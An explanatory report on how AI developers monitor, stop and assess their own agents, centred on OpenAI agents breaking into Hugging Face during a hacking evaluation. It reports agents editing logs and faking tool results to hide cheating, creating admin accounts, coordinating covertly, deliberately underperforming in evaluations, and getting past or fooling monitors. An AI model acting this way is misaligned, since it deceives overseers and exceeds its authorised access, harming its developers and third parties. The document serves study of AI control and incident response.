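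OpenAI has also begun to monitor its models with activation classifiers, which search for warning signs in a model's internal activity as it processes each token, or piece of text. They can work even if the model writes nothing revealing. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that this monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing power and that OpenAI now makes it mandatory for its most capable training runs.

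### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

Monitoring depends on accurate records, and an agent that can edit them can hide its actions from the monitor and later investigators. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. OpenAI found no case in which this changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, and little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers. It would be unwise to assume that future agents will try to fool only an automated grader.

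Logs are safest when the harness and the infrastructure write them and immediately send each entry to storage where the agent's account can't change or delete anything. A log that stays inside a sandbox can disappear along with it. The storage should have different administrators from the cluster, since an agent that takes over the cluster gains its administrators' powers. A machine that suddenly stops sending entries should also trigger an alert.

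The monitoring system's credentials need similar protection. On July 19, OpenAI's agents could read secrets that included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Depending on what such credentials permit, an intruder could use them to see which alerts had fired or to disable some alerts.

An unaltered log can still contain false information, such as the tool results that some of OpenAI's agents faked. Investigators can check a transcript against login and network records, which the agent didn't write, if the company has kept them.

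Agents can sometimes evade monitors of every kind, so a company also needs to keep records long enough to search them again. In August, Anthropic discovered the January break-in because it still had the transcripts.

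## Stopping agents and recovering control

Suppose the on-call engineer believes an alert that a repair agent has used a colleague's storage token. Ending the agent's loop is the obvious first move, but the token still works, any jobs the agent launched are still running, and any files it changed are still in place. A full response has six parts:

1. Halt the agent and everything it started, including subagents and scheduled jobs.
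2. Revoke every credential it held or could have read.
3. Cut the network paths it used.
4. Preserve logs, transcripts and copies of the affected machines.
5. Rebuild any system the agent may have altered.
6. Decide what may restart, and under what conditions.

Some of these steps conflict. Deleting a container stops the code inside it but also destroys its files and memory, which may hold the only record of where a stolen key went. Responders can disconnect the container, copy it, and then delete it. That takes time, and if the agent is destroying data, stopping it matters more than keeping a complete record.

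OpenAI's response in July 2026 shows why it is worth copying files before removing them. Its agents had been storing stolen credentials in a user's account on an outside service. OpenAI preserved the files while removing them from the account and found Hugging Face credentials in them. It then contacted Hugging Face and learned that two of those credentials had already been replaced in response to Hugging Face's own break-in, which is how OpenAI connected the two investigations.

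*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyze the attack logs with Claude models, but safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own hardware and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 events. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. A security team should find out before an incident which model it can use to analyze attack logs.

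### One agent, one kind of job or a whole model

Stopping one agent is enough if the fault is confined to it, for instance because it misread a request, but not if others can continue its work. METR found that about ten hours after one agent started the main message board at OpenAI, another agent with the same task arrived, received the first agent's research notes and began coordinating hundreds of others. Stopping the first agent after that would have left the project running.

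The next option is to stop a class of jobs, such as every run of one evaluation. The scheduler must have reliable labels that show which jobs belong together. It must also block new launches, or an automatic process may restart jobs that responders have just stopped. In August, OpenAI was developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or evaluation task.

Stopping a whole model means ending its training and all its inference, restricting access to its weights, and finding every saved version and every model derived from it. This makes sense if the weights may have caused the behavior, since any copy could then repeat it elsewhere. How disruptive this is depends on who uses the model. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model behind most of the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but OpenAI sells it to the public and kept it available,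 with safeguards that the tests had lacked.

### OpenAI's response after July 19

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face, because it didn't know its agents were responsible. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut the agents out the next day. OpenAI's response began on July 19, with the alert about its package store.

| Step | Date and time (UTC) | Time since the alert |
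|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool raises the alert | July 19, 12:03 | |
| Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs | July 19, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Responders remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disable 311 repositories used for messages, and end six groups of containers that agents had started | First hours of July 20 | 12 hours or more |
| OpenAI blocks all new ExploitGym runs and cuts network paths | July 20 | Within 36 hours |
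| Staff report all workloads from the research model's family shut down, and OpenAI locks down the weights | By July 23 | About 4 days |
| OpenAI ends all training and inference for the research model and its derivatives | July 25 | About 6 days |
| OpenAI shuts down one more saved version from the same family | July 29 | About 10 days |

The first five and a half hours were the most damaging. The alert was about unusual account activity, and responders had to connect it with ExploitGym before they knew what to stop. Meanwhile, the agents took over a host machine and a cluster. One agent created an administrator account at 16:48, and another solved its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

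That administrator account existed until 00:55 on July 20, more than seven hours after the shutdown of runs began. Anything still running that had the password could have used the account. Some evidence may also have been lost before responders arrived. At 17:11, containers and storage volumes that agents had created were deleted. OpenAI doesn't say in its timeline who deleted them, but one possible explanation is that agents were cleaning up after themselves.

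The later dates are harder to reconcile, because if every workload from the model's family had stopped by July 23, nothing should have been left to stop on July 25 or 29. Perhaps OpenAI lacked a complete list of where the model was running. To be able to stop a model quickly, a company needs to keep that list up to date and include rarely used saved versions.

OpenAI moved the saved versions it had found into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began encrypting the saved versions with new keys so that the old keys would no longer work. It also reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and started a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage. The technical report doesn't give a completion date for the rebuild or say when OpenAI replaced the 956 secrets that agents could read on July 19. Some of those secrets would give access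 to other systems if they remained valid.

### Why a partial cleanup fails

An intruder with administrator rights can change almost anything on a system, including the tools responders would use to look for changes. On July 5, OpenAI's responders found an unauthorized account, unauthorized repositories, add-ons that could run commands and altered settings in the package store. They could have removed each of these, but they couldn't know whether they had found every change. Rebuilding avoids this uncertainty because the new system starts from software the company trusts and contains only the data the company chooses to restore.

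Rebuilding a system removes what an intruder has added but does not by itself make the system harder to break into. OpenAI had a rebuilt store online less than six hours after opening the July 5 incident. The rebuild closed the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights, but the new store's software had other undiscovered flaws, and agents were back on the internet about 47 hours later.

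Keys are the most dangerous thing to leave behind. Removing all 22 administrator accounts would have been futile while the store's stolen signing key still worked. Leftover notes and files can be nearly as dangerous. The agents that regained control on July 19 found the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it, and working code for using it.

Repairing the package store also does not remove what a model has learned in training. This is the best reason for OpenAI's decision to stop the research model, even though other models had taken part.

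### Deciding what may restart

When OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, it had met sensible conditions for restarting after an ordinary break-in, but its repairs didn't address why the agents kept attacking the store.

Before the restart, at 12:56 on July 6, OpenAI's logs recorded three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store. All three failed, so the new restrictions seemed to be working. But the attempts also showed that something was still trying to get out, and a cautious team would have investigated before launching more hacking tests.

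The conditions after July 20 were much stricter. OpenAI now approves each type of work separately, with requirements for its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. ExploitGym stayed off, and even lower-risk cybersecurity tests were not automatically allowed to resume. In its first public statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its new controls would slow research.

OpenAI also paused some training of its most advanced models, including Astra, for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns. OpenAI did so partly because of the incident and partly because it had determined that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy required a pause.

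OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, while some larger runs waited longer. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. Restarting the smaller runs first is a reasonable way to test new safeguards, because a failure would probably involve fewer agents. However, smaller runs can miss problems that appear only at scale, such as the message board, which became a problem once enough agents had found it.

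### Who can stop the work

Pausing an evaluation by mistake usually wastes some computing power and annoys the people waiting for results. Letting a real attack continue can do permanent damage. If *p* is the chance that an alert is real, *C* the cost of a pause and *L* the loss that the pause would prevent, a responder should pause whenever

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*.

If a pause costs $20,000 and the loss would be $5 million (both figures are invented), the threshold for pausing is a 0.4% probability of that loss, so a responder who waits to be fairly sure will act far too late.

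The person on call should be able to pause work without approval from a manager or the team that owns the run. Restarting can be slower and involve more people, since it is rarely urgent. The team waiting for the results should not be able to approve the restart by itself. Permission to resume should come through a channel that agents can't write to, because some of OpenAI's agents treated another agent's "GO" as authorization.

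Responders also have to recognize when an incident is both a security problem and an alignment problem. A security team that finds an intruder in a package store will look for the way in, close it and restore the service, as OpenAI's did on July 5, but it may not ask whether the intruder learned the behavior in training and will try again. An alignment team that reads about agents leaving each other notes may see an odd form of cheating and correct the training task, without knowing that the notes are on a server connected to the internet. The message board was alarming mainly because agents were leaving each other notes and the server holding them was connected to the internet.

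OpenAI has since concluded that such behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It plans to add a protocol for misaligned behavior to its existing incident response plan. The protocol will specify:

- which behaviors staff must escalate, and how severe each one is
- which security, safety and alignment teams must take part
- who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart

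The planned triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. The late-May sighting of the board and the June 27 alert would both have qualified. But staff recognized the problem on June 27 and did not stop the evaluation in response, so the response attached to each severity level matters more than the list of triggers. OpenAI has not published those levels or said which roles will have the authority to order a stop.

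OpenAI is building a system that automatically ends the evaluation when nobody answers a page. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. That would have saved hours on July 19, but it would need a very accurate monitor to avoid constantly stopping harmless work.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

All of these measures let the developer decide whether to stop an agent. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the US government make that decision too. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down.

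Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security. The term includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

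If the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

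The bill applies to companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the model must also have cost more than $100 million at market prices.

Under Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the OpenAI break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The sponsors cited the break-in as an example of the danger, but their draft is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed it.

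The exclusion may not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and a lawyer could argue that the agents had left theirs by then. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a lawyer could also argue that the exclusion applies. The requirement that a company offer the model to others is probably a larger gap for internal agents. A repair agent that disabled a monitor could trigger a report if it ran on a commercial model, but perhaps not if it ran on a more capable model that the company used only internally.

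The required abilities also concern only the model and its users. A company could meet that standard and still be unable to find the accounts, keys and jobs its agents had left behind. Finding these took up much of OpenAI's effort on July 20.

In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Kennedy was planning a separate bill in the Senate, where no vote on AI legislation was scheduled.

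## What outside assessors found, and what they could check

Most of what the public knows about agents inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. The main exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use and guard their own agents. METR asked whether those agents could have started a rogue deployment between February 16 and March 16, 2026, and how hard such a deployment would have been to stop.

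### How METR got its evidence

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. METR also asked the companies what their models could do, how staff used and monitored agents, and how fast the models were improving. It wrote a private report for each company, got approval for the non-public facts it wanted to disclose, and then wrote the public report.

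The companies could withhold facts but not veto the report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits. But until a company had approved its own information for release, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left.

METR is unusually open about the other compromises. It marked redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment. It says its need for good relations with the companies influenced such choices. A reader commenting on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. That seems right, so the report is better evidence for the weaknesses METR describes than for the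 absence of others.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent is capable of, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. Testing a model in isolation gives little information about opportunity, which depends on the company's permissions and monitoring.

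METR measured the agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could, and made nothing in four runs.

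The evidence on motive was mostly about cheating. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat about 80% of the time on one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. In another case, the same model was supposed to use GPT-3.5, but the account had no credit left, so it found a free AI model online and used that instead.

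An agent could also start a rogue deployment merely because extra computing power would help it finish its task. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

### What the agents could reach

An agent's opportunity depended first on its permissions. An employee's agent could usually use the employee's normal tools, including those that start cloud jobs, and agent monitoring did not cover some of those jobs. At Anthropic, an agent might have been able to start unmonitored jobs with enough computing power to run roughly one copy of a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reports sandboxing only some of its internal agents.

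In 2025, skeptics predicted that companies would let agents inherit their users' access regardless of what the security team preferred. METR's findings largely support that prediction.

Model weights had better protection at some companies. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to them. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but it was unclear in May whether the rule was in force, and Meta had no publicly known rule of this kind. A rogue agent at Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore have found it easier to run a model through the company's existing services than to copy the weights.

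Monitoring caught many cases of harmful behavior, but its quality varied and METR found that it could fail. The most direct evidence comes from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort and found that they missed some kinds of agent activity altogether.

Nobody was monitoring Rein's notes and brainstorming, an advantage that a model would not have. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had seen that material. Anthropic's best models could also barely tell apart 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies that Rein wrote for getting past the monitoring. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a deeply misaligned Claude within days, or at most weeks, because Claude would have to take so many actions to achieve anything.

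Anthropic has fixed some of the flaws. METR (2026) judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Anthropic received the full 26-page account of the exercise, but only some METR staff saw even a redacted version, so outsiders have to take that judgment largely on trust.

### The conclusion and how it has aged

METR concluded that agents at these companies "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours omits "plausibly" and says that models *now have* the means, motive, and opportunity, which is more than METR claimed.

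METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It does not appear to have published a second edition by early December, so its only industry-wide conclusion is about models that are almost nine months old.

In the spring, METR judged that the most capable models still had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, which made it likely that monitoring this reasoning would work. Of the assessors' findings, this one has probably held up least well. AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, which can solve hard mathematics problems without written working, make it less certain.

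### What the July incident adds

The break-in at Hugging Face came about two months after METR published its report. It supports METR's account of motive, since the agents were trying to finish their tasks and showed little interest in power for its own sake. It also makes a small rogue deployment more plausible, because although OpenAI had launched the agents, some of them created their own administrator accounts and started groups of containers that nobody had approved.

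The incident is much weaker evidence about whether agents could survive a determined shutdown, because OpenAI did not attempt one until July 19, after the break-in was over.

The agents also did little to hide from people. Rein (2026) points out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning, and that agents still seem fairly bad at concealment. Rein cites another case at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

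The incident also cannot show whether METR was right about March. The model behind most of the activity was still in training after METR's assessment ended. It was taking hacking tests with its usual safeguards off, whereas METR was mostly concerned with agents that work for employees. The incident provides no information about Google or Meta either.

### Why a developer's own statement is not assurance

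Assurance means that someone outside the company has checked a claim and was free to contradict it. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. METR later tested the system and estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring. That would leave out at least 6% of that traffic, or 60 times OpenAI's upper limit.

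The two figures may cover different traffic, so OpenAI's number was not necessarily false. But a reader who saw only that number would have badly misjudged how much went unmonitored.

Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters story from October, reports that METR also found several ways agents could in principle have avoided monitoring or restrictions. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. METR hasn't checked the patches, so they have no outside confirmation.

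METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much outside review depends on access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. For their review of the August edition, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions.

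METR had extensive private data for a separate review of the August report's section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It would have been much harder to argue that the models might have crossed the threshold using only the published report.

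Even assessors with access can't check everything. Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead the Frontier Risk Report, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because companies rarely make standardized claims that anyone could prove false. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Assessors can count how much traffic a monitor reads, but nobody can yet measure a model's intentions in a similar way.

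### RAND's security levels

Assessors need a standard to check a company against. The best-known one for protecting model weights is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND. The report defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
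| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Those organizations' top-priority operations |

RAND's security levels first address insider threats at SL3. Among other measures, RAND recommends keeping the model weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people access the weights, and running a program to detect insider threats. An assessor can check whether these measures exist and test them by mounting attacks with roughly the skill and budget that SL3 assumes an attacker has.

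The levels don't fit agents well. RAND's insider is a person, such as a disgruntled employee, but an agent that can discover unknown software flaws may have both an insider's access and the skills of a much stronger attacker. The levels also concern theft, so a company could reach a high level and still be exposed to a rogue deployment on its own machines or to sabotage of its next model.

### Assessors who work inside the company

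Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees who do similar work. The evaluators would normally work in the company's offices and on its devices. Inspectors already work on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat producers.

The case for embedding outside evaluators in the company is strongest for internal agents. A company could build a replica of its monitoring for outsiders to test remotely, but the outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it matched the real system, which changes constantly. Some of the flaws Rein found at Anthropic would have been very hard to guess without knowing its infrastructure. Testing a finished model before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging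 Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

With this access, evaluators could send test traffic through the real monitoring system and see what it misses. They could compare a company's claimed detection rate with the rate they measure, have a model try to escape from a production sandbox, and look up which credentials agents hold. They could also examine versions of a model saved during training, since bad behavior sometimes appears partway through and is no longer visible at the end.

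So far, evaluators have done only part of this. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment of sandboxes and permissions. The published account of Rein's test doesn't cover whether Anthropic's staff responded properly to alerts, and OpenAI excluded the quality of its response from the July investigation. On June 27 the alert worked but OpenAI's staff let the tests continue, so the human response may be the most important thing for the next assessors to examine.

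The work takes time and money. The July investigation took six days on site instead of the planned two, and analyzing the records with AI cost about $400,000. Companies also worry about trade secrets, so Charnock and colleagues suggest restrictions on evaluators who later want to join a competitor, like the one-year ban for some American bank examiners.

They want assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, because findings go out of date quickly. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass it. Serious concerns would go to the company's board and, if nothing else worked, to a government body.

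Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, mainly because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that its people have close social ties to Anthropic's.

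The point about authority is correct, and more access doesn't change it. The point about independence is harder to assess. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, which is evidence against capture, but outsiders can't see which criticisms METR left out.

Investigations after an incident have the same weakness. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, outsiders examined the July break-in only with OpenAI's consent. No government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. The experts want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

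### Testing controls with the developer's own models

A developer can also have its own models attack its defenses, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do with their sandboxes. A model can repeat the same attacks after every change to the system, which no visiting assessor could do.

Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic test of the monitor that detects cheating during training. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of known cheats. Anthropic then had a model try to disguise the caught cheats by rewriting them over several rounds, with access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of the cheats in this test fell below the threshold for a serious alert. Anthropic considers these conditions unrealistically harsh and concludes that the monitor can withstand a single attempt at disguise but not repeated ones.

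Such tests can show that a particular defense fails or that a repair has stopped a particular attack, but not that a defense is sound, because the attacking model may not be capable enough or may not be trying. OpenAI found that Astra, when prompted to, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect this. If a model had aims of its own, its failure to break out of a sandbox would be poor evidence that the sandbox works.

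A similar doubt applies to the monitors, since companies mostly use their own models to watch their own models. Companies can test whether a monitor colludes with the model it watches by mixing records of staged misconduct into the material it reviews and counting how many it reports. 80,000 Hours said in May that companies were not yet doing this at scale because few of them considered collusion a real problem. Outsiders who can't see the results of such tests have to rely on the developer's own account.

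### Legal duties that cover internal use

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule. 80,000 Hours is therefore wrong to say that the law applies only once a company starts selling a model to the public.

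The duty is still weak because the state receives the company's summary of its own assessment, and that requirement doesn't call for an outsider to check it.

Illinois went further with SB 315, passed in 2026, which requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. Developers must also publish a framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. The auditor can determine whether a company follows its own framework, but a company whose framework barely covers internal agents could pass the audit while containing those agents poorly.

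The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

These duties apply to companies that put a model on the EU market. A company that planned to release a model would have good reason to follow the code during development. But if it kept a model permanently for its own research, it could argue that it had never put the model on the market and didn't have to report on it. 80,000 Hours' criticism is stronger for these models, and the gap matters because an internal research model was behind most of the July break-in.

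Reuters (2026) reported that six members of the US House proposed a bill in July that would require independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department to audit the security of the most powerful models. They introduced it alongside the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants US law to require evaluators embedded in the leading companies. This is one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). The others are mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of development at the frontier. Amodei opposes a general pause and says Anthropic has already begun to follow the principles voluntarily.

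David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that protect them from competitors, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* in December. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion. Sacks had already said in September, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that it was up to developers to make their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

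The worry about competition is reasonable, because hosting evaluators takes engineers, lawyers and secure offices, which a company of Anthropic's size can afford far more easily than a small rival. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rule only above a certain size, as the Kill Switch Act would.

However, a purely voluntary system is also unfair, because a company that lets evaluators in risks bad publicity while one that keeps them out does not. If safety were left to developers, the public would also have to rely on figures like OpenAI's 0.1%. The administration doesn't seem fully united either, since Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

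## The case for refusing agents privileged access

A developer's security team can refuse an agent access to sensitive systems without needing a law or an outside assessor. "Refusal" can mean several decisions, though, and a good reason for one may not justify another.

### Four ways to refuse

Suppose an engineer wants an agent to repair failing training jobs and asks the security team to let the agent read every team's logs, restart any job and change the cluster's settings.

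| Decision | What it means for the repair agent | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment | The company doesn't use an agent for this work | A much safer kind of system |
| Deployment without the requested privileges | The agent reads logs and suggests a fix, which an engineer applies | Evidence that the narrower version can't do the job |
| No access until the company meets stated conditions | The agent waits until, for example, monitoring covers every job it can start | Proof that the company has met the conditions |
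| Withdrawal after an incident | The agent loses access it already had | An investigation that finds the cause and a repair that removes it |

A ban on deployment needs the strongest case, since it implies that no arrangement would be acceptable. The decision to withdraw an agent usually has the best evidence behind it, but by then staff may depend on the agent and keys may have leaked. Shutting everything down can also take days, as it did when OpenAI withdrew its research model in July.

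Conditions for granting access are useful only if they are specific enough for an engineer to meet, such as "when the monitor reads every job the agent starts, and someone can stop them all within ten minutes." A condition like "when it is safe" is too vague to work on.

### What security staff have said in public

Security staff at AI developers have given little direct public testimony. Shlegeris's 2025 account is secondhand and doesn't name the staff he talked to. They imagined agents working through small, locked-down systems, which would limit the agents' privileged access but not ban it.

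No security chief at a leading AI developer appears to have publicly called for keeping agents out of the company's own systems. The lack of public calls is weak evidence about what they think, because companies rarely discuss their security measures, and a security chief who argued for this internally and lost would have little reason to publicize it.

In April 2025, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, expected AI-powered "virtual employees" to appear on corporate networks within a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025). Axios added that companies would have to rethink their security to manage these identities or risk major breaches.

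Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, argues that a security chief should make the risk from agents "legible and bounded" and then deliberately accept what the company can manage, rather than refuse agents outright or approve them unconditionally. He asks four questions about each proposed agent: what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much harm it could cause, and how much of its activity the security team can see.

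Clinton tells readers to use these questions to find the conditions under which they would approve an agent. Anthropic's default is to start with a small group of users, watch the results and expand access. But he favors refusing some actions completely. For example, a company that fears losing its production database should remove the delete command from the agent's tools. He concedes that this works less well for agents that control a browser or a command line, because they may be able to delete the database another way.

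The article is also marketing. It appears on the website for Anthropic's Claude products and explains how Claude Cowork meets each requirement the article sets, so Clinton has a commercial reason to help customers approve agents.

### What government agencies advise

The clearest government support for not deploying an agent at all comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping data and commands separate, but language models don't separate the two, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C concludes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use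 case for LLMs" (large language models). This advice is about particular uses, and the word "may" leaves the decision to the organization.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance issued in May 2026 by six agencies from the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what agents already do on AI developers' clusters. But the agencies also explain how to control high-stakes actions, for example by having several agents and a person approve each one. Organizations that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little use for that advice, so the agencies evidently expect exceptions.

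In a blog post summarizing the guidance, reprinted by New Business, the NCSC considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if the organization can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. "Not ready" suggests that the organization could meet these conditions later. Read strictly, the requirement to understand an agent's actions would exclude every current agent, because their choices are hard to explain, as the NCSC points out.

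The NCSC issued further advice in August, after several incidents. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC asks organizations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept. The NCSC acknowledges that some agents may work on live systems with little or no human intervention. For especially risky work, it considers the most robust choice to be an isolated, disconnected environment with tools downloaded in advance. It suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching.

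This advice is less restrictive than the low-risk rule from May, perhaps because the NCSC wrote it for organizations that already plan to give agents a lot of autonomy. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will eventually replace the advice.

In August, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant couldn't undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by repeating that individuals should restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

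The agencies wrote all of this for organizations in general. An AI developer knows more about its models than a bank or ministry does, but it also uses them earlier, sometimes before testing is complete.

### The argument for refusal

Nobody quoted above sets out a complete argument for refusal, but their concerns fit together into one:

1. A security team should approve an account only if it can put a bound on the worst harm the account could do.
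2. The most useful access for agents has no known bound.
3. Nobody can vouch for an agent as a company vouches for its staff, and text the agent reads can steer it.
4. Monitoring and response are too slow or incomplete to make up the difference.
5. The company should therefore refuse the access.

The first two premises would be enough on their own if companies always followed the rule about bounds. But companies give some human administrators enough access to do almost unlimited harm, because they trust those people or expect to catch misuse in time. The premises about vouching and monitoring explain why those reasons might not apply to an agent.

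### Why a bound matters

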